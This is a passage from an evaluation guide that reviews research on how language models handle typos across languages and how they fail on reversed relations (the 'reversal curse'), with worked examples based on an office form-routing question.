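To test whether MulTypo's typos look human, Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language whether the typos in each of 30 sentences looked natural. MulTypo had added the typos to 15 of the sentences. A simpler program had added them to the other 15, using the same four types of edit but without regard to the keyboard layout. Each set had five sentences at each typo rate of 10, 40 and 70 per cent.

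In English, the judges accepted an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages in the results table, although the accompanying text mentions only seven languages. The exception was Arabic, where the judges accepted 6.0 MulTypo sentences and 6.6 of the others. In every language, sentences looked less natural as the typo rate rose.

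The judges' instructions may have helped MulTypo. They gave errors "influenced by the keyboard layout or adjacent keys" as an example of natural typos, and MulTypo differs from the simpler program in using the keyboard layout. In some languages, many judges also had only basic fluency, including 9 of the 15 for Georgian. The test didn't include sentences with real human typos, so it supports the claim that MulTypo's errors look more natural than random ones, but not that they look like real ones. The result is still useful for an English-language office, since all 28 English judges were native or near-native speakers and the difference was large.

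### What MulTypo's typos did to 18 models

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models with public weights from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. The models were small by current standards, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests. The prompts normally included three worked examples.

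Typos lowered average scores in all three model families, but the size of the drop depended on the task. They had the least effect on XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. At a 10 per cent typo rate, the Qwen models' average XNLI score hardly changed, while their average on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, fell from just over 50 to about 45. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, their average fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at a 70 per cent typo rate.

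An office question about a single rule is more like Belebele than MGSM, but the program put typos into Belebele's passages and answer choices as well as its questions. In an office assistant, the user's question may contain typos while the document that states the rule is usually clean. The model can then work from a correctly spelled "Finance Office", so the Belebele losses may overstate the problem.

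Typos also lowered scores less in English than in most of the other languages. At a 10 per cent typo rate, averaged over all tasks, the Qwen models lost 5.6 per cent of their English score and the OLMo models lost 3.0 per cent. The Gemma models gained 2.0 per cent, from 56.4 to 57.5. Typos are unlikely to have helped, so the gain suggests that chance can move these averages by at least a point. The Qwen models lost 17.5 per cent in Bengali, and the OLMo models lost 15.8 per cent in Russian.

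Larger models generally lost less of their score. At the 10 per cent rate, the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma model lost 9.9 per cent and the largest lost 3.7 per cent. OLMo showed a similar trend, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7 per cent. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not make the models less sensitive to typos. Adding more worked examples did not narrow the gap between clean and misspelled questions.

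Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo's typos with the simpler program's random typos on one of the models, the 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma. The table gives average scores over English, German, French and Hindi, with MulTypo first and the random typos second.

| Task | 10% typo rate | 40% typo rate | 70% typo rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (XNLI) | 55.8 / 56.3 | 49.3 / 48.8 | 43.2 / 40.7 |
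| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 76.6 / 74.8 | 64.9 / 63.2 | 61.9 / 56.2 |
| Exam questions (MMMLU) | 43.4 / 35.7 | 37.5 / 33.2 | 31.3 / 30.6 |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 53.8 / 46.9 | 42.7 / 26.0 | 38.8 / 12.0 |
| Translation (Flores200) | 35.4 / 35.5 | 31.4 / 30.2 | 29.7 / 24.2 |

The model did better with the human-like typos in 13 of the 15 comparisons. A Qwen model showed the same pattern across all the languages. Its differences were significant at every typo rate for reading comprehension and mathematics, but at none for sentence inference or exam questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have learned what common human typos stand for because those typos appear in their training text.

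This explanation is plausible, but altered numbers may also have affected the mathematics scores. Zhao and colleagues say that the simpler program ignored the keyboard, but they don't say whether it left numbers unchanged. If it could alter numbers, some of the problems would have had different answers or none, and the drop from 38.8 to 12.0 would partly reflect that. Reading comprehension depends less on exact numbers, and its gap was much smaller, about 2 to 6 points.

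The same study includes a third source of typos, taken from corrections people made to Wikipedia. Not all of these are typing errors, because the set also contains cases in which an editor replaced one word with another of a different meaning. The Gemma model scored lower on this set than on MulTypo's typos in 13 of the 15 comparisons. This seems to contradict the idea that models cope well with human errors, though the word replacements may account for some of the difference.

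Otmakhova and colleagues found that natural changes harm models more than artificial ones, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues. But their natural changes included rewording and grammar, and their artificial change inserted random punctuation, which leaves the words intact. Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of damaging the letters within words. Their result is a reason to use realistic typos in an office test, because random letters may make an assistant look less reliable than its users would find it.

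People writing in a second language can make typing errors as well as "linguistic" ones. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, rewrote standard English in eight second-language varieties and added MulTypo errors at three levels. The combination generally lowered performance more than either change alone. Testers whose users include many second-language writers should therefore test the two factors separately and then together, since testing only one may underestimate the loss.

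### Typing errors in Japanese

People usually type Japanese on a computer by spelling out the sound of a word in Latin letters, which a program called an input method converts into Japanese characters. Typing "sanka", for example, gives 参加, "participation". The program also converts wrong keystrokes, so a typo can produce quite different characters.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested 11 models on 384 multiple-choice questions. They changed about 10 per cent of the eligible characters or words in each question and left the answer choices unchanged.

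| Typo type | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | "sanka" → 参加 ("participation") | 60.9% |
| Transposition | "sanak" → 三亜k (meaningless) | 56.2% |
| Replacement | "nosetu" for "noseru" ("place on") → の節 ("phrase") | 54.2% |
| Homophone conversion | "sanka" → 酸化 ("oxidation") | 60.5% |
| Japanese mode left on | "minecraft" → a mixture of Japanese and Latin characters | 60.9% |
| Full-width characters | "AI" → "ＡＩ" | 61.0% |

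The losses from transposition and replacement come partly from the conversion, which can turn one wrong letter into several wrong characters. In English, "sumbit" still contains all six letters of "submit". The program also replaced vowels with any vowel and consonants with any consonant, ignoring the keyboard layout, so its replacements were closer to O'Brien's "random" type than to keyboard flubs. Slips to a neighbouring key might do less damage.

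Homophone conversion most closely resembles an autocorrect error. The software offers several words with the same sound, and the user accepts the wrong one. In one question about game consoles, this changed "currently" to "original sin", and the model still answered correctly. Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the rest of the question often gives enough information to answer it.

Their method may also explain part of the small effect. They drew the replacements from a prepared list of sound-alike words, so only questions containing a listed word could change, and they do not report how many contained one. On the 128 common-sense questions, no model's score moved by more than one question, as one would expect if the program had left most of them unchanged. The same doubt applies to the two typo types that affect only Latin letters and digits. An average loss of 0.4 points is therefore weak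 evidence that autocorrect errors are harmless, and a tester should count only the items that changed.

### Typing errors in Korean

Korean writing groups its letters, called jamo, into blocks that each represent a syllable. The syllable 감 ("gam") contains the letters ㄱ, ㅏ and ㅁ. A typist presses a key for each letter, so an error happens inside the block. The error may produce another valid syllable or break the block and leave loose letters on the screen.

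In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) applied five types of error to 35,030 Korean exam questions. They changed 5 to 25 per cent of the syllables in each question, or deleted that share of its spaces, and again left the answer choices unchanged. They also checked how often each type occurs in a collection of real Korean input errors. The accuracy figures below are averages over four models and all five error rates.

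| Typo type | Effect on 감 | Share of real keyboard errors | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 감 | | 47.3% |
| Letter substitution | 검, another valid syllable | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| Deletion of the final consonant | 가, another valid syllable | 19.6% | 43.5% |
| Letter repetition | 감 with a loose letter beside it | 12.9% | 45.9% |
| Space deletion | 감, but with the next word joined on | 43.5% | 47.1% |
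| Letter transposition | ㄱㅁㅏ, loose letters | 3.9% | 43.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one error can belong to several types. Space deletion, the most common error, did almost no harm. Lee and Lee think that tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can partly recover the word boundaries. Transposition was the most harmful type and the rarest. The average loss across the five types is about 2.6 points, or about 2.1 if each type is weighted by its share of real errors. A tester with a log of users' questions can weight the types in the same way to better estimate the loss users will experience.

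Deleting a final consonant provides the best evidence in these studies that a typo can be both hard to detect and harmful. The deletion always leaves a valid syllable, just as autocorrect always leaves a valid word. Lee and Lee trained a simple classifier to recognise misspelled questions from a model's internal state, then measured how often it scored a misspelled question higher than a clean one. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The classifier did so 97 to 99 per cent of the time for transpositions, depending on the model, but only 84 to 92 per cent of the time for final-consonant deletions.

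Lee and Lee tried correcting the questions with KoGEC, a model that corrects Korean grammar and spelling, but this did not solve the problem. KoGEC repaired some loose letters but could miss errors that formed valid syllables. It also rewrote one badly damaged question about "accounting information" as a fluent question about "information". On questions with substituted letters, all four models scored slightly lower after correction. An office assistant may have a spelling corrector in front of the model, so the tester should check what text the model receives.

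Warning the models that a question might contain typos had little consistent effect. Asking them to reason step by step raised their scores on both clean and misspelled questions, but for three of the four models it widened the gap between clean questions and those with substituted letters. Qwen3-4B, for example, rose from 50.5 to 53.7 per cent on clean questions but only from 46.8 to 47.9 per cent on those with substitutions. A tester who looked only at the misspelled questions would miss the wider gap.

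## How many typos, and in which words

Besides the type of typo, O'Brien's table includes the number of typos and how critical the misspelled word is. Swapping two letters may have no effect in "the" but cause a wrong answer in "within". To choose sensible levels for these factors, a tester needs to know how a misspelling changes the model's input and which words the answer depends on.

### What the tokenizer does with a misspelled word

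Many tokenizers work from a stored list of merges. Before training, a program builds this list from the pairs of neighbouring characters or pieces that occur most often in a large body of text. The tokenizer then splits each new word into characters and applies the merges in order. The table uses an invented list of five merges, which is enough to build "office".

| Merge | "office" | "offcie" |
|---|---|---|
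| Start | o / f / f / i / c / e | o / f / f / c / i / e |
| o + f → of | of / f / i / c / e | of / f / c / i / e |
| i + c → ic | of / f / ic / e | no change |
| ic + e → ice | of / f / ice | no change |
| f + ice → fice | of / fice | no change |
| of + fice → office | office | no change |

The correct word ends up as one token and the misspelled one as five. Real lists are far longer, so a real tokenizer would probably find larger pieces in "offcie", but it would still be unlikely to produce the token "office". The model looks up separate numbers for each token, so after the typo its input lacks the numbers it learned for "office", and it has to infer the word from pieces that usually mean something else.

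*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), which proposes a way to give models information about spelling, makes the same point with variants of "strawberry". GPT-4's tokenizer splits each variant differently, and a model must learn that all the resulting sequences stand for one word. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos such as "doctro" for "doctor". Tokenizers that use smaller pieces split a word more consistently whether or not it contains an error.

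A model can still understand a word that has been split into pieces. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) examined models that received correctly spelled text split into single characters. The models rebuilt internal representations of whole words, helped by early-layer connections between each word's characters, and their later reasoning depended on those representations. When a word contains a typo, the model has to rebuild it from pieces that are also wrong.

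When a typo turns the form number "T-12" into "T-21", the token sequence contains no such sign of a mistake, because both probably split into the same number of tokens, all of them common.

### Where a model recovers the intended word

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the parts of a model that do this repair. They tested ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to name a word from its dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, the researchers kept only the definitions it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words. This could turn the definition into "a youneg s5wan".

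A typo changes both the spelling and the number of tokens. "Young" is one token, for example, while "youneg" becomes "you / neg". To separate the two effects, the researchers made a third version with the correct spelling but an unusual split, "y / oung". They then scored every neuron, which here means one of the values that a layer computes as it processes a token:

> Δ = s(typo) − max(s(clean), s(split))

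Here, s is the neuron's average activation on each version. A large Δ means that the neuron responds to the misspelling itself, not just to the extra tokens. The researchers called the top 0.5 per cent "typo neurons" and switched them off. For comparison, they also switched off an equal number of random neurons.

| Model | Neurons switched off | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, one typo |
|---|---|---|---|
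| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | None | 100% | 86% |
| | Random | 98% | 87% |
| | Typo neurons | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | None | 100% | 93% |
| | Random | 99% | 96% |
| | Typo neurons | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | None | 100% | 95% |
| | Random | 98% | 94% |
| | Typo neurons | 96% | 91% |

Switching off the typo neurons hurt performance more than switching off random ones, but it hurt performance on clean questions at least as much as on misspelled ones, so "typo neuron" is too narrow a name. Tsuji and colleagues accept that these neurons probably also handle ordinary grammar and word structure, and that their method cannot distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disrupt.

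The positions of the typo neurons suggest that models repair typos in more than one place. Gemma models had many typo neurons in their early layers, while Llama and Qwen models had many in their late layers. Tsuji and colleagues associate both groups of layers with the use of nearby text, because early layers combine pieces into words and late layers turn words back into pieces. All the models also had typo neurons in their middle layers, which earlier research links to the wider context. If that interpretation is right, a short question is a harder test than a long one, because it gives the model less context for guessing the misspelled word.

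The evidence on attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, is weaker. The heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention more widely over the text. But switching them off in the largest Gemma model reduced accuracy on misspelled questions to 67 per cent, while switching off the same number of random heads reduced it to 33 per cent. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so an unlucky choice of random heads may have affected the comparison.

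### How to rank words by criticality

A tester can measure how critical a word is by hiding it and checking whether colleagues can still answer the question. They see the rule and the question with the gap in it, and choose "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". The table shows the likely results for seven words in "Does a traveller meet the deadline by submitting Form T-12 within 5 working days?"

| Hidden word | What might fill the gap | Can the answer be determined? |
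|---|---|---|
| the | the, this | Yes |
| working | working, calendar | Yes, because 5 calendar days never last longer than 5 working days |
| meet | meet, miss | No |
| submitting | submitting, requesting | No |
| within | within, after | No |
| T-12 | Any form number | No, if other forms have other deadlines |
| 5 | Any number | No |

If A is the share of colleagues who give the correct answer, the criticality of a word w is

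> C(w) = A(full question) − A(question with w hidden)

Suppose all ten colleagues answer the full question correctly, nine still do when "working" is missing, and two do when "within" is missing. The scores are 0.1 for "working" and 0.8 for "within". The tester can then treat every word that scores above a chosen cut-off, such as 0.5, as a key term. Leaving a visible gap works better than closing it up, because a reader may otherwise not notice that a word is missing.

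Blanking out a word can show that it matters less than the tester expected. The question "To which office must travellers submit Form T-12?" still has only one answer in the rule when "office" is blanked out. The same is true of every other word except "T-12". This question is therefore unsuitable for testing a misspelled key term, because its only key term is a code.

A word can also be both a stop word and a key term. "Within" is a function word, and ready-made stop-word lists often include prepositions, but the answer depends on it. O'Brien's three values (random, stop word, key term) therefore work better as two separate records, one for whether the word is a function word and one for how critical it is.

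Researchers with access to a model's weights often rank words by gradients instead. They calculate how strongly a small change in the numbers that represent each token would affect the model's prediction. Tsuji and colleagues chose which words to misspell this way, as did Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*. Gradients are fast to compute, but they show which words influence a particular model, which can be sensitive to words that the correct answer doesn't depend on. Developers of commercial assistants usually don't release the weights, so an office tester will often have to hide words anyway.

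### The same typo in three places

With the words ranked, the tester can keep the edit constant and move it. Each question below contains one swap of neighbouring letters:

| Word with the typo | Question |
|---|---|
| Stop word, low criticality | Does a traveller meet teh deadline by submitting Form T-12 within 5 working days? |
| Word drawn at random | Does a tarveller meet the deadline by submitting Form T-12 within 5 working days? |
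| Key term | Does a traveller meet the deadline by submitting Form T-12 wihtin 5 working days? |

All three should still get the answer "yes". If only the last fails across many such sets, criticality is a likely cause. But "teh" is also shorter than "wihtin" and a far more familiar typo, so "wokring" is a better comparison, because "working" is about as long as "within" and has low criticality here.

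Typos placed at random mostly fall in words that matter little. A program can safely swap letters in 11 of the question's 14 words (all but "a", "5" and "T-12"), and only three of those 11 ("meet", "submitting" and "within") are key terms. Suppose a typo in a key term lowers accuracy by 20 points and a typo elsewhere has no effect. A random typo would then lower accuracy by an average of only 5.5 points (20 × 3/11), and a tester who reported only that average would not show which words caused the drop.

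Removing the word altogether gives a useful reference point, since a misspelled word usually still carries some information. For a key term, the tester can calculate

> Share recovered = (A(typo) − A(removed)) / (A(clean) − A(removed))

where A is now the assistant's accuracy. With 95 per cent on clean questions, 90 per cent with the typo and 55 per cent with the word removed, the assistant has recovered 35 of a possible 40 points, or 88 per cent. A result near zero would mean that the misspelled word was no more use to the assistant than a gap. The calculation works only where removing the word clearly lowers accuracy.

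### Numbers and form codes

A changed code or number may be a typo, or it may turn the question into a different one, so it needs its own test items. In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) treated changed numbers separately from misspelled words. Their models read a table of facts and decided whether a statement was true, false or impossible to determine. Misspelling "wrote" as "wotte" in a statement about a comic series did not change the correct label. Changing "has run over 5 years" to "over 10 years" made a true statement false. In one prompt, they told the model to correct misspelled words but generally to leave numbers as they were.

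The researchers' training experiments suggest that handling changed numbers and handling misspellings can conflict. When they trained the small model RoBERTa on 500 more examples with changed numbers, its accuracy on changed numbers rose from 67.2 to 85.4 per cent, but its accuracy on misspelled statements fell from 57.3 to 47.3 per cent. Training on misspelled examples raised accuracy on misspellings by about two points and lowered accuracy on changed numbers by about three. A single "typo" score that combined the two could hide a gain in one and a loss in the other.

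For the T-12 rule, the tester has to check each changed code or number against the documents:

| Change | Expected response |
|---|---|
| "Form T12" | Same answer, because the code is still clear |
| "Form T-21", a real form that goes to Human Resources | "Human Resources" |
| "Form T-21", which does not exist | No such form found; a question whether the user means T-12 |
| "Form T-1w" | A question, or an answer that openly assumes T-12 |
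| "within 4 working days" | Still "yes" |
| "within 6 working days" | Not necessarily, because the sixth day is too late |

As the last two rows show, a different number does not always produce a different answer.

The scorer should also read the whole reply. If an employee asks where to send Form T-21 and the assistant answers only "the Finance Office", the employee cannot tell whether it silently replaced the code. "Form T-12 goes to the Finance Office; I found no Form T-21" lets the employee notice the mistake. The tester should therefore record silent and stated corrections separately, and count silent correction of a code as a failure even when the guess is right.

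### How damage grows with the number of typos

In 2024 Gan and colleagues measured how deliberately placed typos affected language models on reasoning problems. Their program found the words with the largest gradients, tried several typos in them and kept the version most likely to make the model refuse to answer. It then repeated the process from that version. The typos were letters replaced by neighbouring keys, doubled letters, missing letters and extra spaces.

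The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column is a prediction that assumes each typo independently spoils the same share p of the answers that would otherwise have been correct, so k typos spoil a share of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The result for one typo gives a p of about 12 per cent.

| Typos | Accuracy | Share of correct answers lost | Predicted share |
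|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7% | | |
| 1 | 38.6% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 35.4% | 19% | 22% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 38% | 39% |
| 8 | 19.2% | 56% | 63% |

The prediction fits well up to four typos and is somewhat too high at eight. This suggests that each typo adds a roughly independent chance of error, and that performance doesn't suddenly collapse at a particular number of typos.

Four typos chosen by the program reduced Mistral-7B's score to 27.1 per cent, while four in random positions reduced it only to 39.2 per cent. Nouns made up 48.9 per cent of the words the program edited, verbs 16.7 per cent and adjectives 14.9 per cent, and it seldom chose stop words. This supports testing key terms separately, but part of the gap comes from the typos themselves, because the program compared many possible typos and kept the most damaging. Users do not choose their typos this way, so the results are close to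 a worst case.

Gan and colleagues also gave GPT-4 problems with typos chosen to mislead Mistral-7B. GPT-4's score on the mathematics problems fell from 88 per cent to 87 with one typo and 81 with eight. They concluded that typos have negligible influence on a model that understands text as well as people do, but a loss of seven points is not negligible, and typos chosen to mislead GPT-4 might have lowered its score further.

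More typos lower scores on some tests but not on others. *LANTERN* (2026), a study of open models, found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell steadily as the typo rate rose. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, it found no clear trend and suggested that the difficulty of the questions outweighed the effect of the typos. A model that is already guessing has little accuracy to lose. MulTypo's results, at typo rates of 10 to 70 per cent, also varied by task.

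Zero, one and two typos are sensible levels for a short office question. Eight typos leave most words intact in a long mathematics problem but could damage more than half the words in a 14-word question. The tester should also record whether two typos fall in the same word, since two typos in one word ("wihitn" for "within") test the model differently from one typo in each of two words.

### A test of typos in health questions

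*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi et al., JMIR AI, 2026) varied the amount of damage to the text and compared damage to health terms with damage to other words. It tested a GPT model and a Llama model on three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, identifying the type of disease in a medical abstract, and answering questions about a medical note. It tested BlueBERT, a smaller model of an older design, on only the first two.

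Each text had typos, homophones (such as "decease" for "disease") or missing words, at three levels. The levels for typos were 10, 30 and 50 per cent of characters. For homophones they were 10, 20 and 30 per cent of words, and for missing words 10, 30 and 50 per cent. The researchers compared the results with those for the original text and sorted 270 comparisons into four categories:

| Category | Change from the original score | Comparisons |
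|---|---|---|
| Increase | Higher | 38 (14%) |
| Stable | Fell by less than 5% | 113 (42%) |
| Decrease | Fell by 5 to 50% | 104 (39%) |
| Catastrophic | Fell to less than half | 15 (6%) |

Of 270 comparisons, 151 (56 per cent) were stable or improved, so Joshi and colleagues concluded that the models were notably robust. But the study tested eight pairings of model and task, each with three kinds of damage at three levels, which makes only 72 separate experiments. The 270 comparisons appear to come from scoring the same answers with three or four measures, such as accuracy, precision and recall, which tend to rise and fall together.

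Of the study's 72 results, 24 are for typos: 4 improved, 11 were stable, 9 decreased and none were catastrophic. Missing words did the most harm, with no improvements and 4 catastrophic results out of 24. This suggests that models can often use a misspelled word, though the typo and missing-word levels are not equal amounts of damage.

A score can count as stable even when it has fallen enough to matter to users. If accuracy falls from 90 to 86 per cent, the drop is 4.4 per cent of the original score and counts as stable, but the number of wrong answers in 1,000 rises from 100 to 140, an increase of 40 per cent. An average can also stay stable when some answers change from right to wrong and a similar number change from wrong to right.

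Combining "stable" with "increase" also hides instability. On question answering, the GPT model's 27 comparisons included 15 increases, 11 decreases and one stable result. The researchers count 16 of the 27 as stable or improved, although the damaged text changed the score noticeably in 26.

Some of the improvements may reflect a poor answer key. The key labelled one abstract about gallbladder cancer "digestive system disease", but the model chose "neoplasm", meaning a tumour. When a change damaged the word "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the expected label. Gallbladder cancer is both a tumour and a digestive system disease, so the change raised the score by hiding evidence for an answer that was also reasonable.

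The comparison of health terms with other words is less definite than the study's other results. Scores generally fell as medical terms made up a larger share of the damaged words. The models were more sensitive to changes in medical terms at the lowest level of damage, but this difference was no longer apparent at higher levels, possibly because heavy damage leaves too little context to recover any word, medical or not. Joshi and colleagues describe the trends as varied and not obvious in the aggregate, and they give no single estimate of the extra harm. Their results support testing key terms with one or two typos, where a difference is most likely to show.

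The typo rates are also hard to relate to real use. "To which office must travellers submit Form T-12?" has 41 characters without the spaces and question mark, so even the lowest level would mean about four wrong characters, and the highest about 20. The researchers cite an estimate that only about 14 per cent of health search queries contain any typo. The method section describes changing 20 to 50 per cent of the letters in selected nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which could not damage half of all the characters in a text. In the article's example, two of the 18 words are misspelled and about 3 per cent of the characters are wrong. The actual rates may therefore have been lower than the labels suggest.

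### Typo results for models of 2026

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on a recent commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which it tested with a sample size of 100 and a typo rate of 0.1. In the "Thinking" mode, which reasons at length before it answers, keyboard errors lowered average accuracy by 14.7 points, the largest drop among the frontier systems in the study. The standard mode had almost the same accuracy on clean questions, but its accuracy fell less. Across the frontier models, accuracy fell most on GSM8K and least on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

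The study concludes that reasoning amplifies the effect of typos. In Lee and Lee's Korean results, step-by-step reasoning also widened the gap for three of the four models. One commercial model and a small sample cannot establish a general rule, but the drop is too large to support the expectation from 2024 that typos would barely affect capable models.

Lee and Lee also tested two larger models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, which still lost more accuracy from errors in Korean letters than from missing spaces. To check whether their main results depended on which syllables the program happened to change, they generated the whole test twice more. The average for each of their four original models moved by at most 0.07 points. Each average covers 35,030 questions and 25 conditions, so results from an office test will vary far more.

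Evidence from office tasks is less specific. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, tested 11 models on support cases, chat summaries, questions about documents and data extraction. The score they use falls when a changed input alters both the content and the quality of the answer, even if the quality improves. The average was 94.3 out of 100 when an identical prompt was run twice, and 85.5 when the text was slightly changed. GPT 5.2, the best performer, scored 93.3 and 90.7. The changes included spelling, spacing, punctuation, capital letters, tone and paraphrases, so the averages do not show how much of the loss came from typos.

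There appear to be no published typo results for the newest flagship models of autumn 2026. A tester who plans to use one will have to measure directly how well it handles typos.

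## Reversed relations

A language model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to produce it in the other. For example, an employee back from a trip may ask where to send Form T-12, while a new clerk in the Finance Office may ask which forms the office receives. Both questions rely on the same fact, but the answers can differ in quality even if both users spell every word correctly.

In mathematics, a relation is a set of ordered pairs. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, define the problem in these terms. Let A be the set of forms, B the set of offices, and R the relation "goes to", so that R contains the pair (T-12, Finance Office). The inverse relation contains the same pairs turned round:

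> R⁻¹ = {(b, a) : (a, b) ∈ R}

In English the inverse of "goes to" is "receives", and both relations state the same facts.

### Recall, reading and role swaps

Three kinds of test can all pass for a "reversal" test. In the table, T-12 is the only form that the Finance Office receives.

| Test | What the model has to work with | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Only its training, in which the form always came before the office | Which form goes to the Finance Office? | Form T-12 |
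| Reading | The rule itself, in the prompt | Which form goes to the Finance Office? | Form T-12 |
| Role swap | The rule itself, in the prompt | Does the Finance Office submit Form T-12 to travellers? | No |

Recall and reading tests use the same question, but a recall test relies on a fact from the model's training, while a reading test supplies the fact in the prompt. The reversal curse is a failure of recall, so a model can have a severe case and still pass every reading test. The role swap exchanges the two parties in a true statement, which makes it false, so it works as a control item with the expected relation "different answer".

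### The experiments of 2023

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They had GPT-4 invent celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", so that the facts could not already be in any model's training data. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on a small set of new texts. The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A further group of celebrities appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

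| Order in training | Asked for the description | Asked for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 0.1% | 96.7% |

The difficulty of producing a name cannot explain the gap, because accuracy on questions that asked for a name was either 96.7 or 0.0 per cent, depending on the order in training. The researchers also checked whether the model had partly learned the answer. It gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the list, and twelve statistical tests across four model sizes found no difference. Larger models, other training settings and a bigger dataset did not help.

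The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences is a poor imitation of pre-training. They cite Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training examples most influence what a pre-trained model writes. Examples in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples in the opposite order.

In a second experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. They counted its answers as correct 79 per cent of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they then gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in 33 per cent of cases. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him when asked for her son.

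The two percentages are less comparable than they look. The 1,573 pairs are those on which GPT-4 had already succeeded in one direction, so its score on them in that direction is necessarily 100 per cent. The scoring of the reverse questions was also lenient, since one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. A chart in the same study gives 28 per cent, which may be the average over the tries. The reverse questions also name someone far less famous, so direction was not the only difference. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. Both experiments are now of historical interest, but most later work reuses their data.

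### Why next-word training can store one direction only

Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they predict each token from the tokens before it. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training reduces the loss

> L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training on the sentence "Form T-12 goes to the Finance Office" rewards the model for predicting the office from the form. It doesn't reward the model for predicting the form from the office, because "Form T-12" appears before the office does.

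By Bayes' rule, p(A | B) = p(B | A) × p(A) / p(B), so what the model has learned in principle determines the reverse answer. To apply the rule, the model would have to compare how strongly each form it has learned about predicts the Finance Office. The training sentence doesn't teach it to make that comparison.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a single-layer model in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. The model stores its knowledge in one table of weights, with separate blocks for the two directions. Training on forward facts builds up the correct entries in the forward block. In the reverse block, the entry for the right answer ends up equal to the entries for the wrong ones, so every candidate answer would get the same score.

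Lv and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the training objective. They used GLM, which can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in a hidden stretch of text using the words on both sides. After next-token training on the invented celebrities, both sizes of GLM scored 0 per cent on reversed questions. After fill-in training, the smaller one scored 88 per cent and the larger one 74. They then adapted the fill-in method to Llama, an ordinary autoregressive model, and its score on reversed questions rose by about 70 points.

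### Remedies, and how the two directions are stored

The obvious remedy is to write each fact in both orders before training. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, finds that the proposed methods differ in complexity but share the aim of showing models both directions. Ma and colleagues wanted to do without reversed facts. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented marriages, using three kinds of statement:

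- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice"
- "The name of Bob is Bob"

None of these statements leads from Bob to Alice. The model still named Bob's wife correctly about half the time, whereas it almost never did when it had seen only "The husband of Alice is Bob". The researchers call the apparently empty statements an identity bridge. Their explanation is that the model learns to treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as having the same properties, and so carries "wife" over from one to the other.

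The method is very sensitive to wording and name length. It failed completely with the plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice", and accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent for "names" that were one-token numbers to 10 per cent for names of three tokens. The model also learned to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob, and it learned this shortcut much faster than the real relation. The main results may be slightly inflated because they use the training setting that scored best on the reversed questions themselves, though neighbouring settings still reached 42 to 50 per cent.

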